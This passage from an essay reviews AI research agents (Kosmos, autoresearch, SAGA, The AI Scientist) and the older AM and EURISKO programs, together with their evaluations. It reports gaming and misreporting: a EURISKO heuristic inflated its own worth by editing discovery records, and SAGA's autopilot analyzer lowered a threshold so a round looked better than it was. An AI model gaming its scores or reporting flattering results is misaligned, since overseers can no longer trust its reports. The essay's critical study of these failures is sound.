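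In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025), the goal is a research objective written in plain text, with no score to raise. Kosmos works in cycles. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to two kinds of agent, one that analyses the dataset by writing code and one that searches the literature. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record called the world model, which it then queries to propose tasks for the next cycle. An average run involves 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, with about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

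Kosmos uses a world model because a language model can hold only so much text at once. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) explain in the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, that earlier systems could take only a limited number of steps before they ran out of room. The world model is a shared record that lets some 200 separate agent runs build on one another and stay on the same subject. Every statement in the final reports links to the code or the paper behind it.

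Adam, the yeast robot, used a formula to choose the experiment that would narrow down its hypotheses at the lowest cost. Kosmos has no such formula and relies on a language model's judgment to decide what to do next and when to stop. Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos produces its reports once it "believes it has completed the research objective". An objective like "propose mechanisms of vulnerability" has no natural end point, so when Kosmos stops depends heavily on that judgment.

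One published run, on proteins in Alzheimer's disease, suggests that more cycles don't always help. The team generated reports after cycles 8 and 35, and found that the discoveries from cycle 8 made a more coherent story. They wrote new titles and summaries for those discoveries by hand, and Kosmos then produced the final report from the edited versions and the analyses of all 35 cycles.

### From ageing neurons to flippases

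Edison's most prominent example is about the entorhinal cortex, one of the first brain regions that Alzheimer's disease affects. Researchers led by Mathieu Bourdenx at University College London had measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei from the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months. They wanted to know why entorhinal neurons are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere in the cortex.

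Kosmos started by comparing the two groups in old mice and found that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in the entorhinal neurons. A literature search showed that the gene encodes a flippase, an enzyme that moves certain fat molecules from the outer to the inner side of the cell membrane. Other studies had linked the gene to neuron survival and neurodegenerative disease.

Kosmos found that *Atp10a* activity in entorhinal neurons fell as the mice aged, which counts against the simplest explanation, that these neurons suffer from too much *Atp10a*. It therefore turned to the effects of losing the enzyme and tested whether other flippases made up for the loss. They did not, and nine other members of the family also declined.

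Kosmos drew its main idea from this refutation. Flippases keep a molecule called phosphatidylserine on the inside of the membrane. When it appears on the outside, it acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. If ageing entorhinal neurons lose their flippases, microglia may be consuming those neurons. In that case, the genes microglia use to engulf cells should become more active, and Kosmos found that they did.

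Each failed hypothesis led to another that made a new prediction, and the last prediction held, which is the kind of progress Lakatos valued. However, Kosmos had formed and tested the idea on the same dataset, so the later checks on other data are stronger evidence. The team had Edison's data analysis agent test the claim five times on each dataset. All five runs on the original data supported it, as did all five on an independent mouse dataset, though the changes there were smaller. Four of the five runs on human brain data also supported it. In the human data, flippase activity was lower at an early stage of Alzheimer's in the entorhinal cortex, but not in a region that the disease reaches later.

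All of this evidence is about gene activity, so it doesn't show that phosphatidylserine reaches the outside of the neurons or that microglia eat them. Experiments could check both, and Rodriques and Hinks wrote at launch that laboratory work was under way. The repeat analyses were less independent than analyses by five outside groups would have been, because they used one of the agents that Kosmos runs on.

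The finding doesn't quite match the goal either. In the objective they typed, the scientists asked about differences in gene regulation, in particular "transcriptional noise" (erratic gene activity), that might explain why the neurons tend to accumulate proteins. They then asked for mechanisms of vulnerability and resilience. The flippase hypothesis addresses vulnerability by explaining how neurons might be removed, but it explains little about noise or protein build-up. Edison's later descriptions of the run give a broader goal, which the result fits better. Nobody can judge how well a system keeps to its goal if the goal is rewritten to suit the result. Bourdenx's group may well prefer flippases to an answer about noise, though, and good research often turns up something people weren't looking for.

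### What the evaluations measured

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each statement as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos cited.

| Type of statement | How the expert checked it | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis on the same data | 85.5% |
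| Literature | Looked for support in published work | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | Judged whether the conclusion followed, taking the stated results as correct | 57.9% |
| All | | 79.4% |

The synthesis figure is the most important and the least certain. The percentages fit 11 supported statements out of 19. With so few statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. The figure is also generous, because the experts assumed that the results behind each interpretation were right, and about one in seven of the data analyses was not.

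Kosmos's interpretation can be wrong even when its numbers are right, as in a study of cooled mouse brains. One class of fats made up 31.0 per cent of a membrane component in cold mice and 30.0 per cent in warm ones, a statistically significant difference. Kosmos concluded that membrane remodelling was an adaptation to cold. The expert doubted that such a small change would matter, and pointed out that the untreated mice fell between the two groups. Mitchener and colleagues think the main reason for the low score is Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. They hope that training can give it better "scientific taste".

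Mitchener and colleagues say that their test does not cover whether Kosmos chose the most promising analyses, so even a perfect score would not show that it had studied the right things.

Seven collaborating scientists also estimated how long their own groups would have needed to reach the findings of a 20-cycle run. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Rodriques and Hinks call such estimates "intrinsically suspect", but give two reasons to take this one seriously. Human researchers had already made three of the seven published discoveries, and each had taken them about four months. If a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis, the work in an average run adds up to 4.1 months.

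That last calculation adds 375 hours for reading 1,500 papers to 332 hours for doing 166 analyses, which is about four months of full-time work. It measures only the amount of work Kosmos did, so the result would be the same if every paper were irrelevant and every analysis pointless. The survey includes questions about findings, but only seven people answered, they had supplied the goals and data themselves, and several of the collaborators who assessed Kosmos's output are co-authors of the paper.

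The evaluations give decent evidence that most of what Kosmos reports about a dataset is reproducible, and that some scientists who used it were impressed. They don't show how often a typical run finds something worth knowing. The collaborators reported more valuable findings as runs got longer, up to 20 cycles. Rodriques and Hinks doubt that this trend would continue, because in their experience longer runs are more likely to go down "rabbit holes" chasing spurious correlations.

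Experts also need time to find the good results. Each run produces three or four reports with about 25 claims each. No automatic method can reliably identify which claims are true, new and important, so an expert may have to review 75 to 100 of them.

### How much the wording matters

Mitchener and colleagues warn that a run's direction is sensitive to how the scientist phrases the objective. They don't quantify this, but they publish the objectives, which show how much a few words can affect a run.

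The Alzheimer's objective ended with a request for a sequence of events leading to the build-up of tau, a protein that forms tangles in the disease. Proposing a sequence required information about when each event happened. Kosmos went beyond the usual comparison of early and late samples and fitted a curve with a breakpoint to find where a group of proteins outside the cell began to decline faster. It might never have tried this without the request for a sequence.

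In a project on type 2 diabetes, the wording went further. Kosmos ranked genetic variants by a score of its own devising:

score = P × (1 + C + E)

Here P is the probability that the variant itself causes the effect, C is the number of types of data that agree on the effect's direction, and E is a score of up to two points for evidence that the variant disrupts the binding of regulatory proteins. Six of the ten highest-scoring entries involved the same variant, so Kosmos focused on it. Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos devised the score without explicit instruction. Kosmos did choose the formula, but the user's objective had asked it to rank candidates by agreement in direction, experimental evidence and probability of causality, among other criteria.

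Users also learn from one run how to word the next. In the instructions for a project on solar cells, users warned that Kosmos had previously miscalculated a measure of cell performance and told it which values to trust instead. They could not intervene during a run of this version of Kosmos, so rewriting the instructions was the only way to steer it. In three of the seven projects, the focus of preliminary runs also varied with how people had prepared the dataset.

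A user would find it hard to tell which words made the difference, because Kosmos can give different results even when the wording stays the same. Edison's staff often run it several times on one objective to see which avenues it takes. A proper test would need several runs of each wording, to see whether results differ more between wordings than between runs of the same wording. At the launch price of $200 a run, comparing two wordings with five runs each would cost $2,000. A laboratory could easily afford that, but the experts' time to read 30 or 40 reports would be expensive.

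### The 2026 redesign

In May 2026 Edison Scientific replaced this version, which it has since listed as "Kosmos Legacy". In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) explain the change with the example of a user who asked the old system whether they could take two Claritins in one day. The answer is one line in the dosing instructions on the packet of this common allergy tablet. Kosmos instead gathered patents and clinical trial results and built a complex model of how the drug moves through the body.

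The model may have been sound, but Kosmos could not tell how much research the question deserved. "Why is the entorhinal cortex vulnerable to ageing?" is about as long and as simple to read, and could occupy a laboratory for years. The two questions differ mostly in who is asking, what they will do with the answer, and how much harm a wrong answer would do, none of which is in the text. Research done to inform a decision is worth no more than the improvement it can be expected to bring to that decision. Someone holding an allergy tablet needs a yes or a no, and after reading the packet they would gain almost nothing from a better model. The old Kosmos had no estimate of that gain, and with a lot of computing time available, it kept working until it judged its objective complete.

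The new Kosmos is a persistent agent that works mainly by writing code. It can discuss the approach before starting, build a web page showing its progress, and respond to feedback. It can still read thousands of papers or run ten literature searches at once, but users can now request smaller tasks. Edison Scientific's *Building AI Native Biopharma* presents this design as a better fit for the iterative nature of scientific reasoning. Edison says it has validated the new system by reproducing key stages in the development of a cancer drug. The 2025 accuracy figures are for the old version.

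Conversation deals with the Claritin problem by letting a person decide how much work is enough. It also removes the main reason to worry about the exact wording of a goal, since a scientist who sees the work going the wrong way can say so. Both benefits require someone to pay attention, and part of the old version's appeal was that it could run unattended. The new Kosmos will also do some work for which nobody has written a goal. White and colleagues say it will "idly explore" papers and ideas, and can browse social media to see what people are discussing.

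## SAGA: an agent that revises its own objectives

Kosmos works towards a written objective rather than a score. Many other research agents are guided almost entirely by a score that a person chooses. They make changes and keep those that improve it. SAGA (Scientific Autonomous Goal-evolving Agent) also starts from scores, but it can add, reweight or replace them between rounds. Comparing SAGA with a system whose score never changes makes it easier to judge how much freedom this gives it.

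### One file, one metric

In *autoresearch*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) gives an AI agent a small but real program for training a language model and lets it experiment overnight. The agent may change anything in the file that contains the model and its training procedure, but it may not change the file that contains the data and the evaluation. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file, `program.md`. In each experiment, the agent edits the training code, trains a model for exactly five minutes and measures the result. It keeps the edit if the result is better and discards it otherwise. It can run about 100 experiments in a night.

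The metric is bits per byte on text that the model has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of text before reading it, then

bits per byte = (−Σ log₂ pᵢ) / (number of bytes)

A model that predicts well gets a low score. Counting per byte allows a fair comparison between models that split text into pieces of different sizes.

Karpathy instructs the agent to "NEVER STOP" until a person stops it manually, according to Verdent's guide to the project. Fortune (2026) describes the instruction file as including a stopping criterion, but only the individual experiments have one, the five-minute limit. Under the instructions, the agent should also consider code quality, which the metric can't measure. It should reject a tiny gain that makes the code ugly, and always count deleting code without losing performance as an improvement.

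In one run, according to Fortune, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. With that many attempts, luck alone will produce some apparent gains. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and the measurements varied at random, the best would still look about three standard deviations better than average. The improvements also made a larger model train 11 per cent faster, which is more convincing evidence because that test was outside the loop. Karpathy simplified the training code from a bigger project, nanochat, which has a similar standard for contributions. A change must break the speed record while beating the score of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a separate test, and it must work for models of different depths.

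### When the metric is a proxy

These outside checks matter when the goal is a better large model rather than the best model that five minutes can train. Bits per byte after five minutes is then a proxy, and it favours changes that help early in training.

In some problems the metric captures the whole goal. In *EurekAgent*, Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) had agents pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of the radii, so a larger sum is by definition a better packing. The agents reached 2.635999, against 2.635986 for the best earlier AI result, for less than $11 in model fees. They could submit solutions and receive scores but could not read or alter the evaluation code, and each run ended when its time or money ran out. Xin and colleagues expect people to choose the directions and metrics, and agents to do most of the exploring.

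Hiding the grader prevents cheating, but it can't help if the grader measures the wrong thing. Suppose a score S is the sum of the true value V and an error e, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with variances σ²(V) and σ²(e). A candidate whose score is s above average then has a true value that is, on average,

s × σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + σ²(e))

above average. If the variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is error. A longer search finds higher scores, so the error in the winning candidate grows along with the real gain. In practice things can be worse than this, because a predictor learns from known examples and an optimizer moves away from them, to places where the errors may be larger and all in the same direction. A proxy can also fail without any measurement error, as grain weight did in the wheat trials.

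Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, give an example from chemical engineering. They trained a program to design equipment for separating butanol from water and rewarded it only for the purity of the products. Its designs separated the liquids completely but included equipment that had no effect on the separation, because the reward did not penalize it. An engineer seeing this would add cost to the reward and run the program again. Du and colleagues built SAGA to automate that correction.

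### The two loops

A SAGA user writes a goal in plain language and can add background, starting scores and starting candidates. The inner loop is an ordinary optimizer. It takes the scores as given and repeatedly generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best.

The outer loop revises the objectives. A planner, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, turns the goal into objectives, each with a description, a direction (maximise or minimise) and usually a weight. An implementer looks for existing code that computes each objective. If there is none, a coding agent searches the web for a method, writes a scoring function and tests it. If it can't find a reliable way to compute an objective, it sends the objective back to the planner. After the optimizer has run, an analyzer studies the trends in the scores, writes code to examine individual candidates and reports what has gone wrong. The planner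 reads this report before setting the next round's objectives. The analyzer can also end the run if it judges that the candidates meet the goal or that further rounds would add little.

People can take part in SAGA to different degrees. In co-pilot mode, scientists review both the analysis and the proposed objectives. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the analysis, and the planner decides what to do about the comments. In autopilot mode, SAGA runs without human involvement.

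### Designing an antibiotic

For the antibiotic project, Du and colleagues asked for new small molecules that are highly effective, safe and drug-like. They supplied five starting scores: predicted antibacterial activity, novelty, low predicted toxicity, the absence of familiar antibiotic structures, and similarity to molecules that suppliers can make. The optimizer kept a population of 120 molecules and used a language model to combine pairs of them into new ones. It then multiplied each molecule's scores together, so a low score on one measure pulled down the overall score even if the others were high.

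None of the five scores measured drug-likeness, and it fell in the first round. In the published autopilot log for that round, mean predicted activity rose from 0.0008 to 0.1051 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicted safety fell by 0.071. Mean QED, a standard drug-likeness score that combines size, greasiness and similar properties, fell by 0.054 to 0.725.

The analyzer reported a correlation of −0.37 between activity and QED. The more active molecules tended to be larger and more complex. It also found that 80 per cent of the high-activity molecules contained primary amines and 40 per cent contained morpholine rings, chemical groups that the body can break down quickly. A drug containing these groups might kill bacteria in a dish but leave a patient's blood before it had much effect.

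The planner responded with a score for metabolic stability:

score = max(0, 1 − 0.15a − 0.12m − 0.18p − 0.10c)

Here a, m, p and c are the numbers of primary amines, morpholine rings, exposed phenols, and aldehyde or ketone groups. A molecule with one amine and one morpholine ring gets 0.73. The planner also introduced a stricter version of QED that penalizes molecules that are heavy, floppy or too flat. For example, it lowers a QED of 0.70 to 0.51 for a molecule with eight rotatable bonds, a molecular weight of 450 and no other faults. With the new scores, the top 100 molecules shifted towards the combination of high activity and drug-likeness that the brief had asked for.

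A medicinal chemist might well have made the same diagnosis. The remedy is still a crude proxy, because it counts four chemical features and gives the top score to any molecule without them, even if the liver might break it down quickly at another site. Du and colleagues say that experts confirmed the score's correctness, but the published search pattern for aldehydes and ketones also wrongly matches many amides and esters. An optimizer could raise the score by replacing an amine with a fragile group that isn't on the list. Another round of analysis might catch this if the analyzer checked for it.

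The corrections were more ordinary when people were involved. In the co-pilot run, a scientist looked at the top ten molecules, thought some would be hard to make, and asked for a standard score of synthetic difficulty. In the semi-pilot run, the scientist approved the analysis and asked for more antibacterial activity, which was "still pretty low".

### Results in the laboratory

The 2026 revision of the paper reports laboratory tests of 28 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli*. At 128 micrograms per millilitre, four inhibited growth by more than 80 per cent in the presence of polymyxin B nonapeptide, a compound that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to cross. Compound 4 was effective down to 16 micrograms per millilitre, while the other three needed 128. Of the four, only compound 8 had minimal toxicity to two human cell lines at its effective dose. It is also structurally unlike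 known antibiotics, with a similarity of at most 0.28, where 1 means the same structural fingerprint.

Compound 8 is therefore a new but weak hit that needs help getting into the cell. Du and colleagues say its potency and permeability must improve, and they present it as a starting point, which is the only goal of this stage of drug discovery.

The tests provide less evidence about how SAGA performs alone. According to the supplement, the researchers searched two suppliers' catalogues for close neighbours of SAGA's molecules, ran the neighbours through the computational filters again, and had an expert choose which to test. One of the two sets came entirely from co-pilot runs. The 28 molecules therefore reflect SAGA's designs, the catalogues' contents and a chemist's judgement, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

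In a second project, SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to suppress the immune response. The team tested 24 of them, and three bound PD-L1, with dissociation constants of 300 to 400 nanomolar. The dissociation constant is the concentration at which half the target is occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding. Antibody drugs usually bind far more tightly than these nanobodies. In SAGA's nanobodies, the loop that does most of the binding shared less than 20 per cent of its sequence with the corresponding loops in the antibodies and nanobodies the team used for comparison.

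### The version with fixed objectives

To see what the outer loop adds, Du and colleagues also ran the optimizer alone with the starting scores, a version they call SAGA-Opt. In the antibiotic project, SAGA-Opt raised predicted activity, but its molecules had much lower drug-likeness. Its magnets without rare-earth elements did well on magnetisation and supply risk but lacked reasonable thermodynamic stability. SAGA's candidates were more balanced in both projects.

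This shows that the starting scores were incomplete. It is weaker evidence that revising them round by round fixed the problem, because the brief for the antibiotics already asked for drug-likeness, a suitable molecular weight and no problematic substructures. SAGA could read that brief and write scores for these properties, while SAGA-Opt had to work with five scores that omitted them. Du and colleagues then judged both versions on 11 measures. SAGA never saw the measures or their thresholds, but several concern properties named in the brief, so it could anticipate them.

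A fairer baseline would be an optimizer that starts with a score for every item in the brief. If it did as well as SAGA, most of the benefit would come from reading the instructions carefully once. Some results suggest this. All three modes introduced QED in the first iteration, went on to propose similar kinds of objectives, and performed similarly. Du and colleagues also report in the supplement that objectives proposed after the first iteration did not obviously improve the molecules. This is hard to reconcile with the main text, where they credit the metabolic-stability score and the stricter drug-likeness score with raising the pass rate.

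The objectives seem useful outside SAGA. Du and colleagues gave the final autopilot objectives to REINVENT4, an existing program for designing molecules, and it too produced better candidates. This is the same kind of check as trying autoresearch's changes on a larger model, and suggests that the gain comes from the scores and doesn't depend on one particular optimizer. But Du and colleagues again judged the candidates with computational measures. They report no laboratory test of SAGA-Opt's molecules, so nobody knows whether those molecules would have killed fewer bacteria.

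### Whose goals?

| | autoresearch | SAGA on autopilot (antibiotics) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A person asks for a better small language model | The research team asks for safe, effective, drug-like antibiotics |
| Starting score | Bits per byte | Five scores from the research team |
| Changes to the score | Forbidden | The planner adds, drops and reweights scores |
| End of the run | A person intervenes | The analyzer stops it, or it reaches a preset number of rounds |
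| Outside check | Training speed of a larger model | Measures and thresholds chosen by people, then the laboratory |

SAGA doesn't choose its aim in any of the published projects. In every round, the planner and the analyzer receive the user's goal, which Du and colleagues call a "persistent scientific charter". The system revises only the proxies for that goal. Autoresearch can't do this, and a good part of applied science consists of such revisions, but the term "goal-evolving" somewhat overstates what SAGA does.

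In some projects, people restricted even the agent's choice of proxies. The instructions for the nanobody run require eight scores to stay in the set, though the planner may change their weights. The instructions for the butanol project state that purity should remain the focus and advise against adding too many objectives at once, because training could become unstable.

One surprising feature of the nanobody results also came at least partly from a human. The best binder has a predicted helix where nanobodies normally have a loose loop, and Du and colleagues take this as a sign that SAGA can explore beyond conventional designs. But in the co-pilot run, a scientist required such a helix and had SAGA reject every design without one. In the semi-pilot run, the scientist asked only for a more reliable structure in that region, and the planner generated the helix rule.

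The magnet project comes closest to a real change of goal. The team had chosen to measure supply risk by how concentrated each element's supply is. In its third round, the semi-pilot run introduced a different index that directly penalises rare-earth elements, and Du and colleagues suggest that it might replace the original. The new index would probably suit someone worried about rare earths, but it might not suit someone worried about any material with only one or two suppliers. The brief's phrase "low supply chain risk" could refer to either concern.

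Du and colleagues acknowledge two larger limits. SAGA needs objectives that a computer can check, so it cannot handle questions without a verifier. The user also chooses what kind of thing to design. If asked to find a cure for a disease, SAGA could not yet decide whether to look for a small molecule, a nanobody or a piece of DNA.

### Better or merely easier?

A system that can rewrite its score can improve its results by making a high score easier to reach, even without any intention to cheat. The logs contain a small example of how this might happen. In the co-pilot and semi-pilot antibiotic runs, the analyzer compared predicted activity with a threshold of 0.37. In the autopilot run, it counted molecules at 0.16 or above as "high precision" and reported 23 of them. The best molecule in that round reached 0.271, so none would have met the 0.37 threshold. Even the chemists' cut-off for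 the final evaluation, based on earlier experiments, was 0.2. The abridged log doesn't include a reason for the lower threshold, though there may be a good one. Someone who read only the autopilot report would think the round had gone better than it had.

Adding a demanding new score can't make the task easier in this way, but it can hide a loss on other measures. In the second round of the autopilot nanobody run, the planner put more weight on avoiding sequences that cause manufacturing problems. That score improved, while the number of hydrogen bonds with the target and the contact area declined slightly. Whether this was progress depends on how a drug developer would weigh manufacturing problems against binding, and no score in the system measures that.

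Scoring every round's candidates on every round's objectives is a safeguard that takes little extra work. If a revision has only made the objectives easier to meet, the candidates will score better on the new objectives but the same or worse on the old ones. SAGA partly does this with an optional selector, which can rank the candidates from all rounds against the original goal. However, the selector is another language-model agent and may miss the same problems as the planner.

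Checking a score against old data is a stronger test. Laboratories have measured how quickly liver enzymes break down many drugs, so a researcher could check whether the metabolic-stability score ranks those drugs correctly before using it to design new ones. The nanobody project includes a test of this type on new data. Du and colleagues compared the scores of the three binders with those of the designs that failed to bind. SAGA's combined score separated the groups significantly (p = 0.03), and none of the individual measures did. With three binders among 24 designs, that p-value means that a binder outscored a non-binder in very roughly 85 to 90 per cent of possible pairings. This result is promising and is the best evidence in the paper that SAGA can improve an objective as well as satisfy one. But it rests on three molecules, and with so few, a fairly good individual measure could easily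 miss significance too.

The decisive experiment would be to make and test molecules from both SAGA and SAGA-Opt, with the same computing budget and no expert choosing among the molecules. It would have to be large. Four of SAGA's 28 molecules (14 per cent) strongly inhibited *E. coli*. If the true rate for SAGA-Opt, the fixed version, were half that, researchers would need about 290 molecules from each system for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

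## The AI Scientist: a system that rates its own ideas

SAGA can revise its scores, but a person tells it what to design. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners introduced in 2024, needs less direction. A user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system comes up with ideas, tests some of them and writes papers about the results. The ideas may have little in common, so no single measurement can rank them. In the original version, a language model therefore rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

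Programs that rate their own ideas are much older than language models. Two of them, AM and EURISKO, ran into problems that The AI Scientist now faces, and their creator wrote about the failures with unusual frankness.

### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat built AM (Automated Mathematician) in the mid-1970s. It started with concepts from elementary set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics proposed small tasks, such as finding a generalisation of prime numbers, and AM worked through these in order of priority. Others rated the results for usefulness and "interestingness". *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

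*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructs how AM reached prime numbers. Under one of its heuristics, if some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, the program treats the overlap as a new concept. AM found that the factors of some numbers form a pair (7 has only 1 and 7) and made those numbers, the primes, a new concept. It then restricted addition to primes, examined the sums, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

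After this start, AM produced fewer and fewer useful concepts. Lenat first thought it needed new heuristics for the new fields it had opened, so he built EURISKO, which could modify its own heuristics. For years, most of the heuristics it made were useless or worse. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) gives a different explanation. AM had been making small changes to short programs in Lisp, the language it was written in. Many mathematical concepts happen to be short in Lisp, so a small change to one often produced another. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change rarely produced anything useful.

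It's also unclear how much of the mathematics AM found and how much Lenat read into it. According to Haase, AM created a class of lists in which every element was the same symbol, T, and Lenat connected it to the idea of quantity by naming it "Numbers". In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) themselves ask "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complain that the program's techniques are obscure despite its impressive performance, and use it as an example of AI research that gives others little to build on. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. The criticism seems fair, since Lenat needed years to work out why AM had done well, and his eventual answer had little to do with its ratings of interestingness.

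EURISKO gave each concept a worth from 0 to 1000. In a war game about futuristic fleets, the worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because ships carrying them kept losing simulated battles to heavily armoured opponents. EURISKO's fleets won the game's US national tournament in 1981 and 1982. But Lenat, who gave himself 60 per cent of the credit, had gone through the results after about every 12 hours of computing, deleting rules he thought invalid and rewarding ones he liked.

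Ratings of the heuristics themselves were less reliable. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat eventually found out how. Whenever EURISKO recorded a conjecture of high worth, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he had to put a small part of the code beyond their reach. (Another heuristic held that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should go. EURISKO deleted that one among the first.)

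The weakness of The AI Scientist's ratings is that a language model assigns them by reading a proposal, before any experiment that could go badly. The energy gun's worth, by contrast, came from battles that a fleet could lose. The AI Scientist's ideas at least don't edit their own scores, whereas the heuristic could edit the records that determined its worth.

### How The AI Scientist chooses what to study

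*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes the original version. A person supplies a template, a small working program that, for example, trains a language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system then builds an archive of ideas by repeatedly showing a language model the existing archive and asking for an interesting new direction. Each entry contains a description, an experiment plan and the three ratings. The archive can also include review scores from papers the system has already finished.

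To check for novelty, the system searches a database of academic papers for up to ten rounds and drops any idea too close to published work. It then runs up to five experiments, changing its plans as results come in, and writes the paper. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce.

The prompt tells the language model to act as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish a paper that will "contribute significantly to the field". So in practice, an interesting idea is one that the model predicts machine learning researchers will find interesting. That is a reasonable proxy for users who want publishable papers, but users with a practical problem may want something else.

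Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the templates. Their system first writes its ideas as short proposals, and it can search the literature as it writes. It then works through four stages: getting a basic version to run, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see which matter.

Within each stage, the system explores a tree in which each node contains a plan, the code for an experiment and the results. If the code crashes, or if a model that can read images finds faults in the plots, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it later. A language model picks the most promising of the other nodes to develop further, based on performance, how the training went and the quality of the plots. At the end of the stage, a language model picks one node as the starting point for the next stage. The last two stages stop when the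 computing budget runs out. If the main experiments finish much sooner than expected, the system suggests making them more complex.

Only the template-based version rates ideas numerically, but the tree-search version relies more on the language model's judgement, because the model also decides which experiments to continue. Picking the best-performing node suits engineering better than hypothesis testing. If the hypothesis is that a method helps, continuing from the run in which it helped most will favour the hypothesis. The system repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds, which guards against a lucky run but not against code that favours the method for some other reason.

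### Novelty search and the case against objectives

Lu and colleagues took the archive from research on open-endedness, in particular from the tradition of novelty search, an algorithm that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008. Novelty search ignores how close a candidate comes to a goal. It scores each candidate x by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already seen:

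novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ distance(x, xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the k most similar candidates in the current population and an archive of past ones. In one experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. The search usually got stuck in a dead end when they rewarded controllers for finishing near the exit, but it usually found the way out when they rewarded controllers for finishing somewhere new.

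Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extends this to research and invention. The steps that lead to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it. Early computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build a computer. A funder who wanted computers in 1900 would have had no reason to pay for work on vacuum tubes. A search that measures progress by resemblance to the goal will reject such steps. Stanley and Lehman therefore recommend collecting novel and interesting things without knowing where they lead. They make an exception for modest goals, where people can already see the path.

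The main objection to searching for novelty is that novel things are easy to produce and mostly worthless. A robot in a walled maze can finish in only so many places, so a search for new ones will eventually reach the exit. Lehman and Stanley also tried a maze with a gap in the outer wall, which let the robot leave the maze for empty space, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. Machine learning research is similarly unbounded, because anyone can add another term to a training formula and get a method that nobody has tried before.

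A search for novelty in such a large space needs a way to recognise which new ideas are worth keeping. Stanley and Lehman trust people's sense of what is interesting, which comes from long experience. The AI Scientist uses a language model's rating instead, so Stanley and Lehman's argument supports its design only to the extent that the model is good at identifying interesting ideas. The system also has an objective when it feeds review scores back into the archive, which is to produce papers that a conference would accept.

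### The workshop test

Sakana's team then submitted papers to human reviewers at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment. The workshop's theme was the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to work, and the team gave The AI Scientist this broad theme as its prompt.

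The system generated the ideas, code and text, and people selected the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the final three papers for their fit with the theme, correct code and correct formatting. This selection was itself a judgement about which ideas and results were worth pursuing, although Yamada and colleagues point out that without it the system would still have produced the same three papers, among others and at greater total cost. Human authors also submit only their better work, but they choose it themselves.

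The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which. One of the three AI-generated papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45 per cent. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it under a prior agreement. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

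The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. If each of the three papers independently had that chance, there would be a 97 per cent chance of at least one getting in and a 22 per cent chance of no more than one getting in. One acceptance out of three is therefore compatible with papers of average or somewhat below-average quality for the workshop. Sakana's own researchers reviewed all three and judged one good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent of submissions.

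The successful paper tested the hypothesis that neural networks would cope better with new combinations of familiar parts if training penalised large changes in the network's internal state from one step to the next. On artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty did not significantly improve performance and sometimes made it worse. The AI Scientist reported this negative result, in keeping with the workshop's theme.

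A failed idea is worth reading about if there was a good reason to expect it to work. According to the 2025 report, the reviewers appreciated the negative result but said the paper did not adequately explain why the penalty should have helped. Sakana's researchers also found errors in the captions and a possible overlap between datasets. The 2026 paper describes the system as using language models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but they might not be any better at explaining why an idea deserves a test.

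### The automated reviewer

Human reviewers can't read every paper that such a system produces, and Yamada and colleagues warn that it could overwhelm peer review. They built an Automated Reviewer, in which OpenAI's o4-mini writes five independent reviews of each paper and another language model call combines them into a decision. They tested it on human-written papers whose ICLR decisions were public. They compared the results with those of a 2021 experiment in which another conference, NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

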